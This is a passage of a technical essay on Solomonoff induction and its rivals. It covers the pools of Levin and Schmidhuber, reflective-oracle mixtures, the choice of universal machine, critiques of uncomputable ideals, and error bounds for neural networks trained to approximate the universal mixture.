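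This small freedom is enough to print Ω. A program can print Bob's running total, which grows whenever another program halts. Because the total only rises, its string of binary digits only moves forward in alphabetical order, and each digit eventually settles on the right value. A finite program therefore describes Ω completely, although nobody watching it can tell which digits are final.

The corresponding probability assignments are the *cumulatively enumerable measures*. In such a measure, for any sequence x, a program can approach from below the total probability of x and everything after it in alphabetical order. The probability that the output begins with a particular sequence is the difference between two of these totals. For example, the probability that it begins with 01 is the total from 01 onwards minus the total from 1 onwards. The estimates of both totals only rise as the calculation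 proceeds, but their difference may go up and down.

Schmidhuber proved that this pool has a universal member. In his proof, a program lists all the measures of this kind by going through all the machines. It updates a measure only when a machine's output is consistent with the definition, so even a faulty machine yields a measure that meets the definition. The weighted average of the listed measures is also cumulatively enumerable. Up to a constant factor, it equals the measure produced by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine of the new kind.

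Alice, who forecasts with M, loses nearly 10,000 bits on the first 10,000 digits of Ω. If she used Schmidhuber's measure instead, her total loss on all the digits would never exceed roughly the length of the program that prints Ω by correcting its earlier output. Her forecasts would be only limit-computable, but so are M's, and Schmidhuber's measure dominates M. Someone who already accepts M as an ideal therefore has no obvious reason to prefer it to Schmidhuber's measure.

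The new pool treats 0 and 1 differently. Exchanging the 0s and 1s in Ω gives the digits of 1 − Ω. If a correcting machine could print these with a finite program, its output would give ever better lower bounds on 1 − Ω, and hence upper bounds on Ω. Together with the lower bounds we already have, these would make Ω computable, which it is not. Schmidhuber's theorems imply that his universal measure gives positive probability only to infinite sequences that such a machine can print. So Alice would learn Ω but would fall without limit on the sequence with its digits exchanged. Levin's pool treats 0 and 1 alike, since one can exchange the symbols in the output of any monotone machine, and a pool of reasonable methods ought to have this symmetry.

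Schmidhuber also considers machines that may correct their output in any direction. These can print 1 − Ω as well, but many of them never settle on an output, and no program can determine which ones, even if it may revise its answer a finite number of times. There is no longer a universal member, because no limit-computable assignment dominates all the others. The book-length paper includes Hutter's proof of this.

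### Pools with a time limit

Limiting running time gives pools smaller than the set of all computable predictors. A program can list the methods in such a pool, so a mixture of them is computable, but the mixture needs more time than the methods it covers.

A set of predictors defined by an exact time limit can depend on irrelevant details of the machine. A calculation that takes t² steps on a Turing machine with several tapes may take around t⁴ on a machine with one tape, so the set of predictors that finish within t² steps differs between the two designs. The set of all polynomial-time predictors is the same for both, but it still has no universal member, because every polynomial-time predictor has a rival that defeats it and also runs in polynomial time.

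These pools also leave out methods that someone could use. A predictor that takes 2^t steps in round t is slow, but it is practical on a short sequence.

### A pool that contains its own observers

Perhaps the most literal reading of "all programs" as methods of prediction is the set of programs that read the past symbols, possibly toss coins, and either print a next symbol or run for ever. Their forecasts are semi-computable, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that they form a smaller class than Levin's. This smaller class has no universal member, because the proof that M's forecasts are not semi-computable, which used blocks of 1s separated by single 0s, works for any predictor that dominates the computable ones.

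Leike and colleagues get around this by giving every program access to the same unusual oracle. Their aim comes from game theory. In a repeated game, a player who gives positive probability to the other players' actual strategies will learn to predict them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 and called it a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a pool of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect the others' strategies to come from that pool.

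Some small pools contain the best response to their own members, whatever weights a player gives them. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The pool consists of the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", with one strategy for each t and one that never defects first. It loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Usually a player who models a pool has to be more powerful than its members, just as a mixture has to be slower than the predictors it covers.

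A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T prints a 1 after x greater than p?", where T may itself use the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if that probability is above p, and no if the probability that T prints a 0 is above 1 − p. If neither condition holds, it may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether it will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the program were more likely to print a 1, the oracle would have to return yes, and the program would print a 0. Assuming that a 0 is more likely leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to return yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints each symbol with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may return either answer.

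The new pool consists of the programs with access to such an oracle. When a program may fail to print anything, the oracle's answers determine how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1. The completed forecast can be found by asking the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Every member of the pool is therefore an ordinary predictor whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. Leike and colleagues prove that a mixture over these predictors is itself in the pool and dominates every member. Unlike M, this mixture belongs to the pool because of the forecasts it makes.

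Putnam's rival also belongs to this pool, but it does no harm. In each round, the rival queries the oracle to find which symbol has the higher probability under the mixture, and prints the other one. Whenever the mixture's probabilities are unequal, the mixture loses at least 1 bit and the rival loses nothing. If the rival's starting weight is 1/1,024, the regret bound allows at most ten such rounds on average. In all other rounds, the mixture gives exactly 1/2 to each symbol. The oracle's answer may then be random, which makes the rival's next symbol random too, so the rival can't predict it much better than the mixture can.

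Leike and colleagues show that one version of the oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible questions and builds tables of answers to the first k of them, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It tests a table by running the programs involved for k steps and looking for contradictions. It then tries to extend the table by another question, and backtracks if no extension is consistent. Each table has finitely many extensions, so every entry eventually settles, though there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions.

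No program can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem in general. A program that could solve the halting problem could calculate this limit-computable oracle's answer about the program, instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite. Because the oracle answers some questions at random, a program can't learn enough from it to do this.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend the oracles to more than two symbols and construct a strategy that dominates every strategy in the pool. They also say that the 2016 paper, which two of them helped to write, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That paper concentrated on players who don't know the game, and the 2025 paper again uses Thompson sampling for this case. For players who know the repeated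 game, Wyeth and colleagues prove that ordinary Bayesian reasoning leads to a near-equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy.

This pool contains every computable predictor and has a universal member, so it does for forecasts everything that Levin's pool was supposed to do. Its weakness is that there are many reflective oracles, and each defines its own pool. For a program that runs forever without printing anything, one oracle may behave as if the program always printed 0, and another as if it tossed a fair coin. The results about games hold only if all players use the same oracle, and the theory doesn't specify which one.

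### Choosing the universal machine

Choosing Levin's pool still leaves the weights to be chosen. For M, the lengths of the universal machine's codewords determine the weights.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the reverse, that for any semi-computable weights on the pool, some universal machine produces exactly the resulting mixture. Their proof writes each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and assigns codewords of matching lengths. A weight of 5/8, for instance, takes one codeword of 1 bit, worth 1/2, and another of 3 bits, worth 1/8. Choosing a machine is therefore a way of choosing the weights, and calling the result "the" universal prior hides a choice that a Bayesian would have to make openly.

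Someone can use this freedom to get almost any early forecast they want. Suppose M for some standard machine gives a 90% probability that the next bit after 111 is a 1, and they want the forecast to be 0. They can build a new machine that first reads 20 bits. If all 20 are 0s, it runs the standard machine on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints 111 followed by 0s forever. The new machine is universal, and M for this machine gives a probability of more than 99.9999% that the next bit after 111 is a 0.

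On any sequence, the new predictor loses at most 20 bits more than the old one. If the next symbol is a 1, it loses most of those bits at once, and all its later forecasts are exactly the same as the old predictor's. The same construction works after any finite record, such as a million symbols, and replacing the string of 0s with a different favoured predictor can produce any other forecast. The invariance theorem does not prevent this, because its constant can be arbitrarily large.

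Program length does not seem to single out any weights as natural, because the input need not come from tosses of a fair coin. It can come from a biased coin, or from any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and varying the universal machine still yields exactly the same set of predictors. Sterkenburg calls this result, which combines a theorem by Wood and colleagues with one of his own, the representation theorem. With a coin that gives a 1 nine times out of ten, an input of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, compared with 0.001 for a fair coin, so a high probability no longer implies a short input. Sterkenburg infers that M's success comes from its dominance, and that it is unclear what its supposed preference for simple hypotheses contributes.

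There are also universal members that do not come from any choice of weights. Wood and colleagues show that every mixture over Levin's pool must lose some probability at every step. For each program that prints a long sequence, another copies it for n symbols and then stops. Specifying n takes K(n) bits, so the share of probability that stops at length n is at least a constant times 2^−K(n). But a universal member can be altered to lose nothing on the first symbol. The altered version gives exactly 1/2 to 0 and 1/2 to 1, and gives every longer sequence half of what the original gave. Every sequence keeps at least half its original probability, so the new predictor still dominates the pool, but it can't be a mixture because it loses nothing at the first step. Since the convergence theorem needs only dominance, Wood and colleagues leave open whether mixtures have any advantage over such predictors.

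The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate. He imagined feeding random input to one universal machine until it imitates another, then feeding random input to that one, and so on. If the process spent a stable share of its time on each machine, those shares would give the machines weights that don't depend on the starting machine. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all machines. They can exist for some smaller sets, but then one has to choose which set to use.

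A common reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. If a computable process generates the sequence, any two versions of M converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other, with probability 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the objection that M is uncomputable. That answer is to use computable approximations, but approximations of different versions of M need not converge to each other.

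Putnam's construction takes a computable approximation p of M and produces a computable sequence on which p gives every symbol a probability of at most 1/2. A different machine may have a short codeword for a program that prints this sequence, and a computable approximation based on that machine can give each next symbol a probability that approaches 1. The predictions of the two approximations will then never converge, although a simple program generates the data. So a defender of M can appeal to convergence only for predictors that nobody can run, and anyone who runs an approximation still has to justify the choice of machine.

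### The case for and against

| Pool | Holds every computable predictor? | Has a universal member? |
|---|---|---|
| Every conceivable method | Yes | No |
| Definable in arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Limit-computable | Yes | No |
| Cumulatively enumerable (Schmidhuber) | Yes | Yes |
| Programs with a reflective oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-computable semimeasures (Levin) | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that print the next symbol or run for ever | Yes | No |
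| Computable | Yes | No |
| Polynomial-time | No | No |

The best argument that programs are a natural choice is that every attempt to define mechanical calculation has led to the same computable functions. Definitions of "definable" and "fast" don't agree in this way, because they depend on the choice of a language or a time limit. The agreement extends to programs that may never finish, and these include a universal machine. Levin's pool can look like the same idea with probabilities added.

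A second argument comes from the theory of randomness. The logician Per Martin-Löf called a sequence random, relative to a probability measure μ, if it passes every statistical test of a kind that programs can carry out. Hutter relates that Levin found an equivalent definition for computable measures, by which a sequence is random exactly when M never gets more than some fixed number of bits ahead of μ on it. Levin's pool and Martin-Löf's tests therefore detect the same patterns, although they start from different ideas. This is good evidence that the pool is more than a technical device, but it does not show that the pool is unique, because one can replace M in the definition with the mixture over another pool. Hutter suggests that some rival definitions of randomness may correspond to other pools in this way.

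Sterkenburg's objection that Levin's pool is hardly a natural description of methods remains. If we read the pool's members as sources of data, each is a machine with random input that may stop printing. That changes the problem, which was to predict a sequence that continues. Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who accepts the rescaled M, which is only limit-computable, shouldn't prefer a mixture over all limit-computable measures. A defender can answer that this mixture is not itself limit-computable, but that answer relies on a computability requirement that M's forecasts meet only in its weakest form.

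The agreement among formalisms therefore supports the computable predictors, which have no universal member, much more than Levin's pool, which has one. Hutter's weaker requirement lets us take the computable predictors as the pool and use M, which is outside the pool but dominates its members and is at least limit-computable. Levin's larger pool is then only a means of constructing M, so it doesn't have to be natural. But M is not the only candidate, since Schmidhuber's measure and the mixtures with reflective oracles also dominate the computable predictors and are limit-computable.

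## Whether a guarantee over every feasible method can guide a feasible one

M, Schmidhuber's measure and the mixtures with reflective oracles all keep up with every computable predictor, but no machine can run any of them. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that such theories can't guide anyone who has to build a real reasoner.

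### The argument

1. Let S be the set of practical methods, those that somebody could actually carry out. Observations give some information about which members of S are good.
2. Let R be the rule "search S for the best method, given the observations, and follow it". Most theories soften this to an average that gives more weight to methods with better records.
3. R can compete with the best member of S, because it has access to all of them.
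4. R is usually not in S. In Solomonoff's theory, S holds the computable methods and R is uncomputable. In logical induction, S holds the polynomial-time traders and R takes longer than they do.
5. Anyone who builds a reasoner builds a member of S. If searching or averaging over methods is a good idea, the builder can include as much of it as a machine can carry out, and the result is still a single member of S.
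6. So R adds only the part of the search that nobody can carry out.

For example, suppose a programmer finds that averaging a thousand models improves the forecasts. The program that averages them is already in M's pool. Any advantage M has over it comes from the rest of M's sum, which the programmer can't compute.

Nostalgebraist also thinks it misleading to call good practical methods approximations of R. A very successful chess player's moves would resemble those of a rule that consults all possible players and weights their moves by past performance, since the rule gives strong players more weight. But the player consults nobody and follows only one method.

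In a later comment, nostalgebraist compares such ideals to a joke theory that rationality consists of doing the most rational thing and remembering to drink enough water. Most rational behaviour fits this theory, but only because of the first clause. Similarly, an ideal can seem to explain methods that people found without it. People valued simple explanations long before Solomonoff, and neural networks did not come from Bayesian first principles.

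The argument seems correct when S contains everything feasible. Nostalgebraist notes that it doesn't apply to a smaller S if some feasible method lies outside it. The forecasters A, B and C form such a set, because their mixture is easy to run and isn't one of the three. The mixture's guarantee is a good reason to use it. The same is true for ten chess players whom someone can consult.

The proof of the regret bound is the same for three forecasters as for all programs, so the argument leaves the theory of mixtures intact. It counts only against treating the pool of all programs as a source of advice. The chess comparison fits less well for a program that averages the first million programs on M's list, because that program carries out part of M's sum, while the chess player carries out no part of the consultation. But we can prove a guarantee for that program only relative to those million,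 and the guarantee doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

### Is the rule ever a member of the set?

Daniel Filan, who had worked on speed priors with Hutter and Leike, objected to step 4 in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay. If S is the set of all semi-computable semimeasures, the Solomonoff–Levin mixture is in S and dominates every member, so it is wrong to say that we can compare it only with methods weaker than itself.

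This is true of M's probabilities for whole sequences. But its forecasts are only limit-computable, so there is still no procedure for finding out what M predicts for tomorrow. Filan's S is also no longer the set of practical methods from step 1, since it contains M, which nobody can run. Step 5 concerns what people can build, so adding methods they can't build to S doesn't affect that step. Filan agreed that the theory fails for reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, because the theory predicts only computable environments.

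Another reply appeals to fixed points. With reflective oracles, the mixture belongs to its own pool, so step 4 fails. However, every member of that pool has access to an oracle that no machine can supply. The theory can explain why a reasoner with the oracle is well designed for a world of equally powerful reasoners, but it doesn't help us judge a robot with a small processor, whose designer has to choose among methods that run without the oracle.

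Levin's universal search is a better counterexample to step 4, because it is an ordinary program in the pool it matches. But its slowdown is enormous, so a method can belong to the pool and still be impractical.

The commenter Vaniver replied that practical searches over methods do exist. In *neural architecture search*, for example, a program tries many designs for a neural network and concentrates on the kinds that have worked. Vaniver described this as sampling from a set of strategies, weighted by performance. The search can reach all of these strategies in principle but evaluates only a few.

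Such searches are useful, but they are also members of S, and the guarantee in step 3 doesn't carry over to them. R competes with the best method because it takes account of every method. A search that samples programs by tossing a coin for each bit would need about 10³⁰ attempts on average to find a particular 100-bit program. Practical searches do much better when good designs resemble each other, so that a fairly good one leads to a better one. Their success depends on this feature of the problem, which a guarantee that holds whatever happens can't rely on.

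Vaniver also suggested a theory of limited Bayesian reasoners who can add and remove hypotheses. They could explain giving a hypothesis no weight by saying they hadn't thought of it. This resembles Schurz's growing pool, and it avoids nostalgebraist's objection because the pool always leaves out some feasible methods.

### The ideal as a standard

One can also accept that R is not a procedure and still value it as a standard. Sterkenburg compares this view to *ideal epistemology*, the search for norms that limited reasoners can approximate but never fully satisfy, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data.

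M can serve as a standard to some extent. Suppose a predictor loses 900 bits on a record of 1,000 symbols, and someone later finds a 300-bit program for M's universal machine that prints the record. M loses at most 300 bits on this record, so the predictor lost at least 600 bits more than M. The comparison has to count the program's length, because every record has some program that prints it, and every predictor would look bad in hindsight if length were ignored.

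The comparison can show that a predictor fell well short of M, but generally not that it came close. That would require ruling out much shorter programs for the same record, which no program can do in general. Even when the comparison does show a shortfall, the forecaster learns the pattern and what to do differently from the 300-bit program rather than from M.

Sterkenburg adds that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine whose short codewords all lead to that predictor, while the codewords for all other methods are longer than some finite limit. M for this machine, cut off at that limit, amounts to the chosen predictor. Even the indifferent rule, which never learns, counts as an approximation of M in this sense. So describing the history of machine learning as progress towards M is empty unless one specifies the machine and the limits.

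The advice to approximate M is also weak, because every computable approximation loses the guarantee of convergence that distinguishes M. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Defenders would add weighting the hypotheses by simplicity. He answers that every predictor favours what is simple by some measure, so defenders must also argue for a particular measure.

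Jesse Clifton and a coauthor make a broader objection to deriving rules of reasoning from good performance. Some arguments for Bayesian reasoning show that anyone who violates its rules will sometimes choose an option that is certain to be worse for them than another. Clifton and his coauthor reply that avoiding such choices only requires acting as if one had some set of probabilities and preferences. This doesn't require calculating with them, and it doesn't determine which probabilities to have. Guarantees of good long-run performance, including the one for logical induction, assume that outcomes keep arriving and that one can try again after a mistake. Neither assumption holds for someone who wants to know whether an action will improve the distant future.

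The regret bound for mixtures partly avoids this problem, since it holds after every symbol and not just in the limit. But the mixture's weights change only when outcomes arrive. Until then, its forecasts depend entirely on the starting weights, and the bound holds for any positive starting weights. Clifton and his coauthor conclude that one must also rely on principles that aren't based on performance, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. This seems right for questions that are never answered.

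### Networks trained on random programs

No program can calculate M, but one can easily sample from it by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on such samples.

Their method is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a system practises on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. Each task is a random program, and the network predicts its output symbol by symbol. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average log loss. If the sequences come from a mixture, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture. The network can therefore learn to forecast as the mixture does without anyone calculating the mixture's weights. After training, the network's internal settings stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has seen so far.

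Some programs never finish, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. They proved that training would lead to the rescaled version of M if the limits, the data and the network's capacity all grew without bound and training always found the best settings. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

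As a test, they trained the same types of network on a simpler family of sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. An exact optimal mixture can be computed for these sources. The largest *Transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models, matched that mixture on sequences of the training length, and another type came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn to act as a mixture over a limited pool.

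The results for random programs are harder to interpret because there is no exact optimum to compare with. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on M's loss, calculated from the probability of the program that generated each sequence after removing that program's useless instructions. All the networks did better than this bound on average, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But the bound ignores every other program with the same output, so M may also do much better than the bound, and the comparison can't show how close the networks came to M.

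The networks trained on random programs were also slightly more accurate than chance on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On those tasks and on the simpler sources, Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed to generalise to 1,024, whereas M's guarantee holds for any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that they can't guarantee that their networks share M's universality.

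The ideal did lead to something new here, since nobody had trained networks this way on the output of a universal machine. This counts against the claim that such ideals only explain existing methods. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* tries to go further with an ideal for learning which universal machine to use, but concedes that this ideal is as uncomputable as M and that ideas drawn from it may be equally impractical.

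### What a small average error can hide

A trained network never matches the mixture exactly. Let η be the average number of bits by which the network's total loss exceeds the mixture's when the data come from the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what a small η guarantees about a single source. They use a universal mixture that includes only sources that never stop producing output. They measure error as the sum, over all rounds, of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones.

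For a source with starting weight w, the total expected error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

An exact mixture has η = 0, which leaves only the logarithm. For a source of complexity K in the universal mixture, w is about 2^−K, so the bound is of order

K + η·2^K.

With η = 0.001 and K = 20, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,050. With K = 10 the second term is about 1, and with K = 30 it is more than a million. To keep the second term at 1 for a 500-bit source, η would have to be about 3 × 10^−151 bits.

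Li and Teng prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a source always produces one fixed sequence, and the mixture gives the beginning of that sequence a probability of q = 2^−20.

1. Build a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after this beginning, where it gives probability 1/2 to each symbol for the next N rounds of the sequence.
2. Under the mixture, data reach each of these rounds with probability at most q, and each guess costs at most 1 extra bit. The average cost is therefore at most qN bits.
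3. With η = 0.001, this allows N = 1,048 guesses.
4. If the source really is the one with this sequence, the beginning occurs with certainty, and so do all 1,048 guesses. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 524, and loses a full bit.

Completing the proof requires infinitely many sources for which q is at most a constant times 2^−K. The proof uses sequences that begin with m 1s, then a 0, then m bits that are hard to compress, and then 0s forever. The initial 1s give the number of hard-to-compress bits. Without them, the description of the source would need extra bits to specify where the irregular part ends, and the lower bound would be weaker.

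The logarithm that keeps the exact M's penalty down to K bits doesn't protect an approximation, so the exponential factor from universal search returns.

The excess error due to approximation is much smaller if we average over sources according to their weights. It is then at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 for η = 0.001. This is consistent with the large error in the example, because a source with a weight of 2^−20 and an error of 524 adds only 0.0005 to the average. The failure would therefore hardly show up in a test that draws its tasks from the training mixture.

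The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate mixture. If changing the machine alters K by at most 10 bits, Li and Teng's bound on the mixture's average error contains the term 4¹⁰ × η, which is about 1,050 when η is 0.001. This is only an upper bound, but it makes the invariance theorem much less reassuring about trained predictors than about M.

They suggest devoting a fraction λ of the training data to an important family of sources. The second term for that family then becomes η/λ, however rare the family was before. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, it is 0.01. They also suggest training on the square of each sequence's total loss, which makes large losses count for more. The second term then becomes a square root, though η now measures a different excess and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

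The results have two limits. Suwandi's result on expected loss implies that no computable predictor keeps η bounded at every length, so the theorem applies to real predictors only up to a fixed length. The lower bound concerns a predictor built to fail in one place, so it shows that a low average loss can't rule out such failures, but not that training produces them. Li and Teng think their theory helps to explain why systems with good average scores can fail on rare tasks, but they report no experiments. They also say that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked and revised them. The construction above is short enough to check by hand.

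### Predictors that guide actions

An agent that plans with a trained predictor also chooses the situations in which it will need predictions. Suwandi extends the analysis to this case, where one policy chooses the actions during training and another takes over afterwards. Let κ be the largest factor by which the new policy makes some situation more likely than the training policy did. If the training policy took a branch one time in a hundred and the new policy always takes it, κ is at least 100.

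Suwandi proves that the excess error can be of order κ·η·2^K for infinitely many computable environments within one universal mixture. With κ = 100, η = 0.001 and K = 20, this is about 105,000. In the construction, the error occurs on a branch that training seldom took, after observations have revealed a rare environment. Total squared error can't exceed 2 per round, so an error this large requires a long sequence. A computable predictor can also have an error this large, although its program may depend on the environment and the length of the sequence.

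The factors 2^K and κ don't always multiply. An environment's rarity matters only to the extent that earlier observations have distinguished it from the others. If all environments look the same until the last prediction, only κ remains.

Planning can make matters worse, because a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a string of 20 binary actions. Every string gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except the string of twenty 0s, which gives it with probability 1/4. The model wrongly assigns this string a probability of 3/4. Training used random actions, which produced this string about once in a million attempts, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. But the planner picks this string, so its expected reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

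The opposite mistake is possible even when η is zero. The model may badly underestimate the value of an action that was never taken in training, and the planner then keeps avoiding that action, as with the slot machine that the agent never plays.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the model's estimate of a policy's expected reward under the mixture is at most √(0.35·c·η) plus the probability that the policy enters a situation it makes more than c times as likely as training did. With c = 100 and η = 0.001, the square root is about 0.19. The estimate is therefore fairly reliable for a policy that mostly stays in familiar situations, even if it occasionally enters one that training never reached. But the bound applies only to the average over environments, and a policy can be as good as the best one on average and still fail completely in a particular environment.

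Suwandi applies the results to agents that hand control to a human mentor when their expected reward falls below a threshold. An approximate agent makes the same decision as the ideal one only if the expected reward is far enough from that threshold. The guarantee is weaker still after an unusual history, because the average error may come entirely from that history. If the history had a probability of 1/1,000 in training, an average excess error of 0.001 bits allows an excess error of one bit from that point on.

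### Does the ideal explain why learning systems work?

Grau-Moya and colleagues think the ability of large language models to learn new tasks from a few examples could be seen as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". These models train on enormous and varied data by minimising log loss, and larger models more closely approximate the best predictor for those data. M is the best predictor in the limiting case where the data include every computable pattern.

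Another argument, which Sterkenburg discusses, starts from the networks themselves. In work from 2025, Mingard and colleagues chose a network's internal settings at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, and each function's frequency roughly followed 2 to the power of minus its complexity. They measured complexity with a standard compression algorithm because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. They saw a qualitative similarity to M, which also allows all hypotheses and strongly favours simple ones, and suggested exploring the connection to understand why such networks generalise well.

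Sterkenburg finds the observation interesting but doubts that M adds anything to the explanation. The compression algorithm is one computable measure of simplicity, and other measures would favour other functions. If networks succeed because real data are simple by this measure, the match between the network and the data explains the success. The guarantee that holds for M doesn't hold for the network, although calling the measure a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity makes it sound universal. Every computable learner does well on some kinds of data and badly on others, and he thinks it is more useful to find out which kinds those are.

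The results on approximation support him. A defender of the exact M can say that the choice of weights hardly matters in the long run, but the choice of training data can determine whether a trained predictor learns a pattern at all. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that language models train on books, code and conversations written by people, which suit human tasks much better than the output of random programs does. They plan to look for distributions of programs that come closer to human interests.
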